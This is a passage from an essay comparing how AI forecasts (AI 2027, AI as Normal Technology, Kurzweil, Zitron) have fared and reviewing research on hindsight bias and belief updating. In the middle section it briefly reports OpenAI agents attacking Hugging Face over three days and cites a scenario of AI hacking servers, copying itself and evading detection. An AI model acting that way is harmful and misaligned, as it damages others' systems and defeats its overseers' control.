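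AI 2027's forecasts for the end of 2026 also have mixed results so far. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $55 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of $2.5 trillion. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. But in September OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg. The scenario also has China nationalise its AI research, merging it over a year. There were no obvious signs of this in September, when VentureBeat reported that Xiaomi was releasing models to compete with DeepSeek's, but the scenario's deadline hasn't passed.

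### Was 2027 the most likely year or the median?

The title of *AI 2027* led some readers to think that its authors expected AGI in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note explaining that 2027 had been their "modal (most likely) year", and that their medians were somewhat later. The mode and median can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving before 2027, 14% in 2027, 11% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 7% in 2031 and smaller chances after that. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2031, and there is an 81% chance of no AGI by the end of 2027.

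Scott Alexander's launch post, *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", so the note wasn't an excuse invented later. Still, the misreading was easy to make, because *AI 2027* called its scenario a "best guess" and used "median guess" for how quickly AI would improve during 2027. Lifland told AXRP that the timeline had been similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. It seems to have started as his median and become the group's most likely year by publication.

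The medians for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and cheaper, all moved later during 2025.

| Author | Median in April 2025 | Median in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland | 2031 | 2035 |
| Larsen | 2031 | 2033 |

They attribute these changes to events and to improvements in their forecasting model. In February 2026 Kokotajlo gave 2029 as his median for the full automation of coding, and Lifland gave the early 2030s. Full automation of coding should come before strong AGI, so these dates are not necessarily a partial reversal.

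If the title names only the most likely year, it is much harder to refute, because an uneventful 2027 would be little evidence against a forecast that gave that year only a 14% chance. The story's predictions for specific dates, such as the one about SWE-bench, should still be judged on whether they came true on time.

### What would count against "normal technology"?

Interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people. They could have claimed vindication, but their guide called the reaction "strange". They had predicted that AI would affect society slowly even if capabilities improved rapidly, so a weak model did not support their view and a breakthrough would not undermine it. This response was honest and follows from the original essay, but it also means that no test score can prove them wrong.

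The guide made the thesis even harder to disprove. It said that the core was a way of understanding how AI affects society, not any specific effects, and that this was "a very weak claim" which many readers found almost tautological. A tautology can't be proved wrong, but the original essay's prediction that large economic effects would take decades could be. When the *AI 2027* team asked what the world would look like in 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that it would be pretty much like 2025. That is their nearest equivalent to a dated scenario, but they didn't say how different the two years would have to be for the answer to count as wrong.

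They have named some developments that would count against them. One is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. They admit in a footnote to the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if this happens. In July 2026, in a conference keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan said that the framework held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. But he said the term could mean anything from "glorified hyperparameter search", a kind of automated trial and error, to replacing all the world's AI researchers. He argued that even success in the lab wouldn't suddenly put everyone out of work. The distinction is sensible, but he didn't say how far along that range AI would have to get before he would reconsider.

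According to a commenter on *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, Narayanan gave another condition in an interview, saying he would significantly change his evaluation if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. In the keynote, he reported that agents' accuracy had risen dramatically over about two years, but that their reliability, as his team measures it, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. By his standard, such an assistant probably hadn't arrived by the time of the keynote, but someone who already gives an agent most of their office work might disagree.

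Narayanan isn't a sceptic in the usual sense, and he rejects the label in *Arvind Narayanan*, an interview Mounk published. In the keynote he even agreed that AGI was already here, if that means AI whose present abilities could transform the economy after a couple of decades of adaptation. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do "any task in the economy that you can specify precisely enough". He could defend this bold-sounding prediction even if people are still doing some task in 2045, by saying that nobody has specified it precisely enough.

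### What both groups agreed in advance

In July 2025, members of both groups met for a two-day workshop and looked for near-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. That November, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor described their areas of agreement in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

The AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology groups agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, possibly including ARC-AGI-3. Astra's scores on that test ten months later therefore did little to support one forecast over the other. Both groups had allowed for the result in writing, unlike most people who claim afterwards to have done so. They disagree about how much such scores matter for real work. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*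 similarly notes that people may expect human-level AI to take a long time because they distrust benchmarks rather than because they expect slow progress on them.

Two of the shared predictions have fared worse. The first was that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously "for long periods" before strong AGI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face over three days, and METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. It is debatable whether three days is a long period. The second was that AI would still be unable to "independently discover new science" in early 2029. In October 2026, according to The Next Web, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an unreleased model. If mathematics counts as science, and people did little to steer the model, both groups were wrong by more than two years.

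The attack on Hugging Face is also evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim in their guide that keeping AI under control without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents and failed. But it then paused some training and later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that companies have commercial reasons to avoid poorly controlled AI. In *AI 2027*, an AI system that might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and evade detection appears in January 2027, and at least the hacking happened six months earlier than that.

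AI's growing role in research seems to favour *AI 2027*. Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. *AI 2027* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were growing 1.9 times as fast as before. The two figures match partly by coincidence, because METR's compares two periods and includes every cause of faster progress.

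Evidence also supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Their *At a glance* lists an August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on two case studies. In a paper on two such studies, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) report that agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but that the original researchers rejected both results.

Both groups can also cite the same study of jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found no widespread displacement of workers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But they also found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, which resembles the trouble *AI 2027* predicted for junior engineers.

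Research on persuasion has been equally inconclusive. Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in 2025 that charitable giving is a poor test of whether AI can make people act against their own interests, since people often give voluntarily, but they didn't say what evidence they would accept.

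### Which predictions failed

*AI 2027* made more predictions that clearly failed than *AI as Normal Technology* did, but mainly because it made more predictions that could be proven wrong. The table lists verdicts on claims from both texts and from Narayanan and Kapoor's later guide.

| Claim | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A $500 billion valuation by June 2025 | *AI 2027* | Failed, four months late |
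| 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | Failed |
| Leading company three to nine months ahead in late 2025 | *AI 2027* | Failed, by its authors' estimate |
| $18 billion in annualised revenue in 2025 | *AI 2027* | Held |
| $55 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | *AI 2027* | Held early, if the press reports are right |
| Takeoff during 2027 | *AI 2027* | Too early to judge |
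| Slow adoption where mistakes are costly | *AI as Normal Technology* | Probably held so far, but no threshold |
| Large economic effects take decades | *AI as Normal Technology* | Too early to judge |
| No AI advantage in persuading people against their interests | *AI as Normal Technology* | Can't be judged without an agreed test |
| Controlling AI isn't particularly hard | 2025 guide | Doubtful after the Hugging Face attack |

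The groups disagree most clearly about whether strong AGI will arrive within the next decade. In their joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if anyone develops and deploys it in that time, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. Lifland's median forecast is 2035, so he gives it about a 50% chance by then. Narayanan and Kapoor haven't given a probability, but if theirs were 5%, the arrival of strong AGI by the end of 2035 would favour Lifland by a likelihood ratio of 10 (0.50/0.05), while its absence would favour them by only 1.9 (0.95/0.50). Someone would still have to decide whether it had arrived, and Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that people may not know whether AGI exists even after someone has built it.

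## Kurzweil and Zitron: prediction records checked by others

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027* themselves, and Marcus graded his own predictions for 2025. Outsiders have checked the records of two other forecasters, one from each end of the debate. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who became a director of engineering at Google, has argued since 1990 that technological progress keeps accelerating. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes the newsletter *Where's Your Ed At*, argues that generative AI has little use and that the industry is a bubble. Both have large followings. Dan Luu, a programmer and blogger, found both of their records very poor.

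### How Kurzweil reached 86%

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* includes a description of the world in 2009. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of its predictions and rated 115 "entirely correct", 12 "essentially correct", 17 "partially correct" and 3 "wrong". The first two groups make up 86% of the total. This figure spread widely, partly through an article by the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

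Three of Kurzweil's four labels contain the word "correct". The blogger Daniel Miessler had a similar problem when an AI system graded his own statements about AI. The first version of *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI* had ten categories, and readers noticed that seven of them were "flavors of being right". The next version had five categories.

Diamandis explained "essentially correct" as being off by a year or two. If those 12 predictions count as failures, the score falls from 86% to 78%. The drop is small, but Kurzweil has particular reason to care about dates. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he says he began studying the pace of technology because he realised that many technology businesses build what they intended to build but fail because their timing is wrong. A company that relied on a forecast that was off by two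 years could fail for the same reason.

Other ratings depended on a generous reading of the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", such as rings and earrings. When the blogger Michael Anissimov listed this as a failure, Kurzweil replied that people were pinning iPods to their blouses and that hearing aids now contained computers. But an iPod pinned to a blouse is hardly embedded in it, and very few people had a computer in an earring. Kurzweil's examples showed only that such devices were possible, but he had predicted that they would be common.

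### Two outside checks

The researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 on a scale from true to false, with a middle option for predictions they found impossible to decide. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that slightly more than 10% of the ratings fell into the middle category and that the rest were split roughly evenly between true and false. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an "acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

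Getting half the predictions right is far better than chance, and Armstrong pointed out that even 30% would be. Most possible specific statements about technology ten years ahead will turn out to be false, so random guesses would score much lower than 50%. How much lower depends on the predictions, and some of Kurzweil's were much safer than others.

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise for the book's predictions about 2019, and Kurzweil did worse. A prediction graded "false" can still be a near miss, though. Software that transcribes and translates ordinary conversation became good some years later than Kurzweil expected, but few people in 1999 would have expected it so soon.

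Luu's 2022 review of well-known futurists was much harsher. He checked the Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions that Diamandis had cited, as archived when the article came out, and found that 7% were accurate. He later said these were the exact predictions behind the 86% figure. But Kurzweil calculated that figure from his own 147 items, which may not match the list written by Wikipedia's editors. Some of the gap between 86% and 7% may come from the different lists rather than from how strictly each man graded.

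Luu also criticised how Kurzweil arrived at his predictions. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years the gain would exceed a year per year, at which point the average person's remaining life expectancy would stop shrinking. Luu puts the actual annual gain at the time at about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 Kurzweil expected to reach the same milestone by 2029, 18 years later than he had first predicted.

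Luu chose most of the futurists from a Wikipedia list, so he couldn't pick only those he expected to do badly. Michio Kaku scored 3% and Patrick Dixon 10%. For comparison, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters, which he acknowledged could introduce bias. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, mostly by making very conservative predictions and betting against other people's rash ones. That score doesn't show that Caplan could have described 2009 better than Kurzweil did.

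### Luu's review of Zitron

Luu examined AI scepticism in 2026, after seeing a Reddit post that mocked Zitron's record. The post came from a forum for people who want AI to progress faster, and he wondered whether its author had picked the worst examples. Luu had read whole books by the futurists, but he thought Zitron repeated himself so much that the same method would have yielded only a few predictions.

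For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed predictions that ChatGPT had misread, that couldn't fail, or that were close to tautologies. He concluded that Zitron had generally been wrong about both what AI could do and the finances of AI companies.

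Some of Zitron's predictions clearly failed. Google had forecast that its Gemini chatbot would reach 500 million users by the end of the year. Zitron said the number was so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired for it, and he named the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Gemini reached 750 million. *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) quotes another item from Luu's list, in which Zitron thought even $10 billion was an implausible sale price for Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools, but it sold for $60 billion.

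Zitron also said the AI bubble would pop "No later than Q2 2026". He didn't define a pop, which could mean a fall in share prices, the bankruptcy of a large AI company or an end to new investment. The forecast failed on any ordinary reading, because none of these had clearly happened to the industry by the end of June. In September, OpenAI was still seeking money at a much higher valuation than in March.

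Zitron's claim in November 2024 that Meta was "kind of a dying company" is harder to judge. Meta's revenue grew by 22% in both 2024 and 2025, and by 30% in the first half of 2026. Luu admits that someone could still argue that Meta is dying but hasn't died yet. But Zitron also said that AI products were spreading because the big technology companies no longer knew how to grow. Google's and Microsoft's revenue also grew by at least 14% in each of those years, so that explanation looks wrong whatever "dying" means.

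### How Zitron and his defenders responded

Zitron doesn't seem to have replied to Luu directly. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Nick Heer reports that when Vanity Fair asked Zitron about his wrong predictions since 2024, he said he had learned a lot in those two years. Luu's list of failures runs to November 2025, late in that period.

After that date, Luu found mostly statements that couldn't fail or hadn't yet come due. Zitron had decided that dates weren't very useful and that it was better to define what would count as the bubble popping. In *AI Bubble 2027*, published in Where's Your Ed At, he mocked the *AI 2027* team because they "can't even commit to a prediction", although they had published many dated predictions and later graded them. He then listed the conditions he believed would burst the bubble. Naming conditions fixes one fault of the earlier forecast,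 but without a date, a forecast can stay open forever.

The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* also found that Zitron's work had become less concrete, and linked this to the economic case getting harder to make. For example, he said in Vanity Fair that large language models were probably a $30 billion-a-year industry once "all of the insane financialization" was removed. Anthropic alone had reportedly passed twice that in annualised revenue by July, but Zitron did not specify which revenue counts, so he can answer that much of the money comes from the financing he had excluded.

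Zitron's defenders often reinterpret his predictions much as Kurzweil reinterpreted his own. In 2024 Zitron wrote that generative AI could only get better "in a linear fashion", and that he saw no signs that its underlying design could do significantly more than it already did. A commenter called simianwords quoted this on the forum Hacker News as a failed prediction. Another user replied that AI does improve linearly on benchmarks, so Zitron had been right. Epoch's index gives this reply some support, since it has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. But the reply defends only Zitron's minor point about linear progress. His main claim was that the technology was near its limit, and two years of steady improvement contradict that.

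Zitron had also written that AI video wouldn't get "truly fixed" just by waiting a year. One defender argued that "fixed" meant becoming a viable business, and cited the closure of OpenAI's video app Sora. Anyone who took "fixed" to refer to the quality of the videos would have judged the prediction by different evidence. Luu reports that others say Zitron isn't wrong, "he's just early". Kurzweil gave himself a year or two of leeway for 12 predictions, but nobody has set a time limit for Zitron's.

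In IT Brew's interview *Ed Zitron on AI bubbles, government subsidies, and more*, Zitron said that what AI models can do is "basically the same" as a year earlier, but allowed that they "might be better at coding". His defenders can also point to this exception. Like Marcus's exception for very narrow uses, it excludes from the claim the occupation in which AI has been most useful.

### Was Luu fair?

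Luu's selection of items is more neutral than that of a hostile Reddit post, but nobody can tell what ChatGPT left out. A chatbot may find famous failures more easily than forgettable successes, because people write more about the failures. Luu believes Zitron's writing contains many more failures than the Reddit post listed, though Luu didn't take a random sample.

Luu's removals both helped and hurt Zitron's record. Most of the predictions he removed because he thought ChatGPT had misread them would have counted as failures. But he also removed a forecast that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. The Reddit post had quoted only the part about collapse and marked it false, but Luu noticed that the full forecast was true because OpenAI had raised the money. He excluded it because a company whose costs exceed its revenue nearly always has to do one or the other. That is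 sensible, but anyone who compares Zitron's record with someone else's would have to remove the other person's easy successes too.

Luu wasn't always careful with Zitron's wording. He first took one unclear prediction to be about GPT-5, then changed his mind when a reader pointed out that it was probably about GPT-4.5. He also combined two statements, one from December 2024 that AI products had been "trapped in amber" for over a year and one from January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year before. He argued that together they imply no progress since December 2023. But several small changes can make a large one, so loose claims of "no real change" in each period don't necessarily mean there was none overall. Luu acknowledges this but thinks three years is too short for it to matter.

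He also inferred Zitron's confidence from the strength of his language, and rated some predictions at 99.9999% or higher, though Zitron gave no such number. If Zitron's insults about firing people are partly for show, he may have been much less certain, and each failed prediction should count less against him.

Luu is more generous to the programmer Steve Yegge. He scored 50% of Yegge's predictions as accurate, but argued that Yegge did better than the score suggests because his misses were well reasoned and pointed in the right direction. Kurzweil's admirers say much the same about him. But Luu didn't raise Yegge's score for this, and he gives reasons for thinking that Kurzweil and Zitron reasoned badly. For example, he cites the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who checked a spreadsheet that Zitron had used to estimate Anthropic's revenue and found that it counted the first ten days of March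 twice and left out the first ten days of February.

Luu says his review almost certainly contains errors, because reading so much bad reasoning made him careless, and that a team of independent graders would do better. Armstrong's volunteers were closer to such a team. A second grader might overturn some of Luu's verdicts on vaguer claims, but it is hard to imagine a fair grader marking the predictions about Gemini and Cursor as correct.

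### Splitting claims and adding easy ones

Independent graders' reputations don't depend on whether a prediction was right, and if there are several graders, their disagreements show which predictions are unclear. But they still have to decide how many predictions a sentence contains, and that choice can change the score a great deal.

Suppose someone makes five predictions and two come true, a success rate of 40%. One of the failed predictions is that by 2030 most homes will have a robot that understands speech, connects to the internet, costs less than a car and cooks dinner. In 2030, shops sell plenty of robots with the first three features, but few homes have one that cooks. A grader could split this prediction into four, one for each feature.

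| Claim about 2030 | Result |
|---|---|
| Household robots understand speech | True |
| Household robots connect to the internet | True |
| Household robots cost less than a car | True |
| Most homes have a robot that cooks dinner | False |

There are now eight predictions, and five are true, so the success rate has risen to 63%. A grader could instead divide one point among the four parts of the original sentence, which makes the score 2.75 out of 5, or 55%. This inflates the score less but still gives the forecaster credit for saying that robots would connect to the internet.

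Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by dictating to a computer, "but keyboards are still used". The claim about dictation was plainly false, and the one about keyboards was almost certain to be true. In January 2010 he counted 108 predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and rated 102 of them (94%) correct or essentially correct. Later that year he counted 147 in the same book. His score fell to 86%, so he can't have recounted just to flatter himself, but the eight-point difference came entirely from how he chose and graded the predictions.

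A forecaster can also raise their success rate by adding safe predictions. Someone who gets 2 of 20 difficult predictions right scores 10%. If they add 80 nearly certain ones, such as "Google will still exist next year", and all 80 come true, they score 82%. Luu argues that correct predictions like the one that OpenAI would collapse or raise money, however many there are, give readers no reason to trust the forecaster on anything difficult.

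Graders can exclude predictions that were clearly almost certain to come true, but many predictions look obvious only afterwards. To separate hard predictions from easy ones, graders would need to know how likely other informed people thought each one was at the time. Hardly anyone recorded such estimates for Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 or Zitron's in 2024.

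## Experiments on how people reread predictions after the outcome

Even people who recorded a probability tend to misremember it once they know the outcome. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, along with the excuses people make for failed forecasts and how they interpret mixed evidence. Nearly all their experiments are about politics, crime or climate change, so applying the results to believers and sceptics about AI is an inference, though a fairly natural one.

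### Remembering a forecast

In February 1972, just before President Richard Nixon's visit to China, students in Israel estimated the probability of 15 possible results, such as a meeting with Mao Zedong. Students also did the same for his visit to the Soviet Union that May, again with 15 possible results. Two weeks to several months later, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they thought had happened.

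Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, report that about three-quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% after two weeks and 84% after several months. The typical distortion was large:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

By this formula, a student who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it about 61%. The formula summarises medians, some based on very few answers, so it only roughly predicts what any one student would remember.

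The effect was much weaker for events that the students believed had not happened. Only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which could easily be chance. Later summaries tend to leave this out. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, calls the results "clear" and gives the example of participants who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely but later recalled thinking it likely. The 1974 report, however, doesn't give results for individual events.

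Fischhoff (1975) found a related effect in people who had made no forecast. When he told them how an event had turned out and asked them to answer as if they didn't know, they still gave that outcome a higher probability than people who hadn't been told.

Later research confirms that hindsight bias is real but usually modest. Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham (1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, larger for events that happened than for events that didn't. Rebecca Guilbault and colleagues (2004) combined 95 studies and put the average at 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, if answers follow a bell curve, about 65% of people who know the outcome would give it a higher probability than the typical person who doesn't. In 2021 a team including the psychologist Gilad Feldman replicated one of Fischhoff's 1975 experiments.

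The essay *Hindsight bias* gives the usual advice to write predictions down in advance, but a written prediction helps only if someone rereads it. The students in the Nixon study had written theirs down and still misremembered them, because they couldn't look at what they had written. Students who had made no forecasts, and only guessed afterwards what they would have said, showed much the same bias.

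Rereading a prediction also corrects only distorted memory, which Blank and colleagues describe as one core form of hindsight bias among others. Someone can look up a forecast, see a probability of 20%, and still feel that the outcome was obvious all along.

Fischhoff and Beyth worried most about how misremembering a forecast affects learning. Suppose someone gives an event a 30% chance, is unprepared when it happens, and later remembers having given it 50%. They may decide to prepare for 50% events in future, which leaves them just as unprepared for the next 30% event. By the students' own account, about 10% of the events they had originally rated impossible happened. Almost all of these surprises were missing from the forecasts as the students remembered them.

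No published experiment seems to repeat the Nixon study with forecasts about AI, though one would be easy to run because sites such as Metaculus keep their users' old probabilities. The closest evidence from AI is METR's first trial with software developers, who predicted that AI would speed them up and still believed afterwards that it had, although it had slowed them down. Their mistake wasn't hindsight bias, because nobody had told them the result.

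### Tetlock's experts and their excuses

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed an early case of opposing sides each feeling they had been right. In Effective Altruism's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that American liberals had feared Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's radical reforms, but afterwards nearly everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives said American pressure had forced the Soviets to change.

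Tetlock then spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported the results in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). In part of the research, experts estimated beforehand how likely an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. These estimates implied how far they should change their minds once the outcome was known. Experts who had been right grew more confident, as they should, but those who had been wrong changed their minds much less than their estimates required. Tetlock's *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* examines the defences such experts used and how well these protected their confidence. Four of the defences also appear in arguments about AI.

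**"I was almost right."** The expert claims that the predicted event nearly happened, or that something similar did happen. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this when they judged *AI 2027*'s passage about coding agents in Slack and Teams correct in spirit.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025 he told the New York Times, for its article *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He also said he had been speaking only about analysing images, which is one part of a radiologist's job.

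**"An outside shock intervened."** In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. A year later he wrote on Twitter that the functionality still looked good for 2020 and that regulatory approval was the big unknown, which would let him blame regulators if the robotaxis didn't appear.

**"It was a mistake on the safe side."** In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it was worried about malicious use. It released the model that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release, wrote in 2025 that releasing it immediately would probably have been fine in hindsight, but that this didn't make it responsible given what people knew in 2019. His argument fits this defense, although OpenAI's concern was a warning more than a forecast.

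Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that the experts often described their own failed predictions as near misses, but almost none of them made the same allowance for other people whose predictions failed. Some experts who had started out confident in their forecasting ended up sounding like radical sceptics about whether anyone could forecast at all.

Tetlock tested some of the experts' excuses by changing how he scored their forecasts. The experts who did worst were mostly those he called hedgehogs, who explain events with one big idea. If their errors had really been near misses or sensible caution, they should have scored as well as the others once the scoring allowed for these. According to Collins, none of Tetlock's adjustments closed the gap.

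### When an excuse is fair

These defences are sometimes true, because a reasonable forecast can still turn out to be wrong. *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch* quotes a passage on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who concluded that a failed judgment by American intelligence agencies was wrong but reasonable, though he didn't excuse the agencies. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, makes a similar point about a general who expects to win a battle and loses. A single defeat can't show whether he judged badly or was unlucky.

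An excuse is much more convincing if the forecaster mentioned it before the outcome. OpenAI did this in 2019, when it described withholding GPT-2 as a precaution and an experiment. Musk did so only partly, because he mentioned regulators when he made his forecast, but as an obstacle he expected to overcome, at least in some places. Narayanan and Kapoor are a better example, since they had already written down the view that kept them from claiming victory after GPT-5.

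The excuse also needs evidence from outside the forecaster's own theory. Musk's excuse fails here because Tesla's software still needed an attentive driver throughout 2020, so regulators weren't the only obstacle. By contrast, the audit of SWE-bench Verified independently supports a partial excuse for *AI 2027*'s missed target on that benchmark.

Finally, the forecaster should be willing to accept the same excuse from an opponent. Zitron's defenders say he is "just early" about the AI bubble. Amodei's defenders could say the same about his forecast that AI would write 90% of code, which may have come true for Anthropic's merged code about a year late. Anyone who accepts only one of these excuses needs a reason that doesn't depend on which side they are on. One such reason is that Amodei's percentage was rising towards a stated number, whereas Zitron's defenders have no comparable measure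 of how close the bubble is to popping. But even if people accept the excuse for Amodei, his forecast still missed its deadline.

The defence that "only the timing was off" also needs a time limit. Hinton said "perhaps ten" years, which meant 2026, so his defence is less of an afterthought than it sounds.

### Two sides read the same studies

People also disagree about what new evidence means when it first appears. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 undergraduates two invented studies, one of which found that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Half of the students supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each side thought the study that agreed with it was more convincing and better done. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it fits what one already believes. Both sides also reported that reading the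 two studies had strengthened their original views.

The second finding has held up less well than the first. Lord, Ross and Lepper asked the students how much their views had changed. When Arthur Miller and colleagues (1993) measured attitudes directly before and after reading, they found little sign that the two sides had moved apart, though people still reported that their views had hardened. People may misjudge how their opinions change, much as the students in the Nixon study misremembered their predictions.

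Guess and Coppock (2020) ran three large survey experiments, one of them on the death penalty, to test for a backlash, in which evidence against people's views makes them hold those views more strongly. They found no sign of one. This is encouraging for resolvable predictions, since it suggests that clear evidence usually moves people in the direction it points, though not necessarily very far.

People may weigh evidence unequally even when it is clear. Sunstein, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues told people that scientists now expected either more or less warming than previously thought (*How People Update Beliefs about Climate Change*). People who doubted man-made climate change responded to the good news but not to the bad. Strong believers did roughly the opposite. AI sceptics who react more to a failed product than to a record test score might be doing the same thing, but nobody has shown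 this in a comparable experiment.

### How ambiguous events push people apart

*Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation* (Fryer, Harms and Jackson, 2019) models how two people can see the same events, reason almost correctly, and still end up disagreeing more. In the model, the world is in one of two states, for example fast or slow AI progress. Some events clearly favour one state, while others are ambiguous and occur equally often in both, so they should not change anyone's beliefs.

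The people in the model make one mistake, which is to interpret an ambiguous event based on what they currently believe and then remember only that interpretation. Someone who thinks progress is probably fast remembers the event as evidence of fast progress, forgets that it could have meant something else, and uses this memory to update their belief. Fryer and colleagues call this "double updating" because the existing belief counts twice, first when the person interprets the event and again when they combine that interpretation with the belief.

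Suppose two observers start out close together. One thinks there is a 60% chance that progress is fast and the other thinks there is a 40% chance. They then see five ambiguous events, which might include GPT-5's release or Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. Each observer counts every event as favouring their own side by 7 to 3, a likelihood ratio of 7/3. The first observer's odds go from 60/40, or 1.5, to

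1.5 × (7/3)⁵ ≈ 104

That is a probability of about 99%. The second observer's odds shrink by the same factor.

| Ambiguous events seen | First observer's probability of fast progress | Second observer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 78% | 22% |
| 2 | 89% | 11% |
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 2% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% |

They should still be at 60% and 40%, because the events contained no information about which of them was right. Yet each now feels they have been right five times. If they had instead seen one clear event, which both had agreed beforehand would favour fast progress by 7 to 3, they would have moved to 78% and 61%, slightly closer together than before.

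The second observer's belief is also hard to reverse. After the five ambiguous events, this observer would need to see six clear events in favour of fast progress to think it more likely than not, and would count any new ambiguous event as evidence against it.

Whether people in the model eventually learn the truth depends on how many events are ambiguous. If clear events point the right way 70% of the time and the fraction of ambiguous events is π, someone who believes the wrong state remembers this share of events as supporting it:

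π + 0.3 × (1 − π)

This is more than half whenever π is above about 29%. Such a person may then become increasingly certain of the wrong answer, no matter how long they keep watching. The order of events also matters, because a few early ones can determine how someone interprets everything that follows.

The mistake is understandable, because people often have to react to an event before anyone knows what it means, and a verdict is easier to remember than every possible interpretation. Fryer and colleagues' 2015 draft shows that this approach is close to the best available for someone with limited memory who cares mainly about being right in the short run. It is also reasonable for someone with strong evidence that AI is improving quickly to suspect that a disappointing test result is a fluke, but it is a mistake to then count that result as further evidence of fast progress.

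### Testing the model

Fryer and colleagues tested the model online with 608 people, who read summaries of real research on climate change and the death penalty. For each topic, two summaries supported each side and two were ambiguous. Participants gave their opinion on a 16-point scale, rated what each summary showed, and then gave their opinion again.

People's starting beliefs slightly affected how they interpreted the summaries. The correlation was about 10%, although people at the two extremes of belief differed by 0.8 standard deviations. According to the draft, perfectly rational readers would show the same effect, so it doesn't distinguish the model from ordinary updating.

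The evidence that people moved apart is weaker. Opinions about climate change became more spread out (p = 0.04), but opinions about the death penalty showed no significant change (p = 0.45). More than half of the participants moved further from the average opinion on at least one of the two topics, but slightly inconsistent answers alone could explain this. If each person had a 30% chance of drifting away from the average on each topic for that reason, 1 − 0.7², or 51%, would do so at least once. Everyone read the same summaries, so there was no comparison group to show how much answers drift without any reading.

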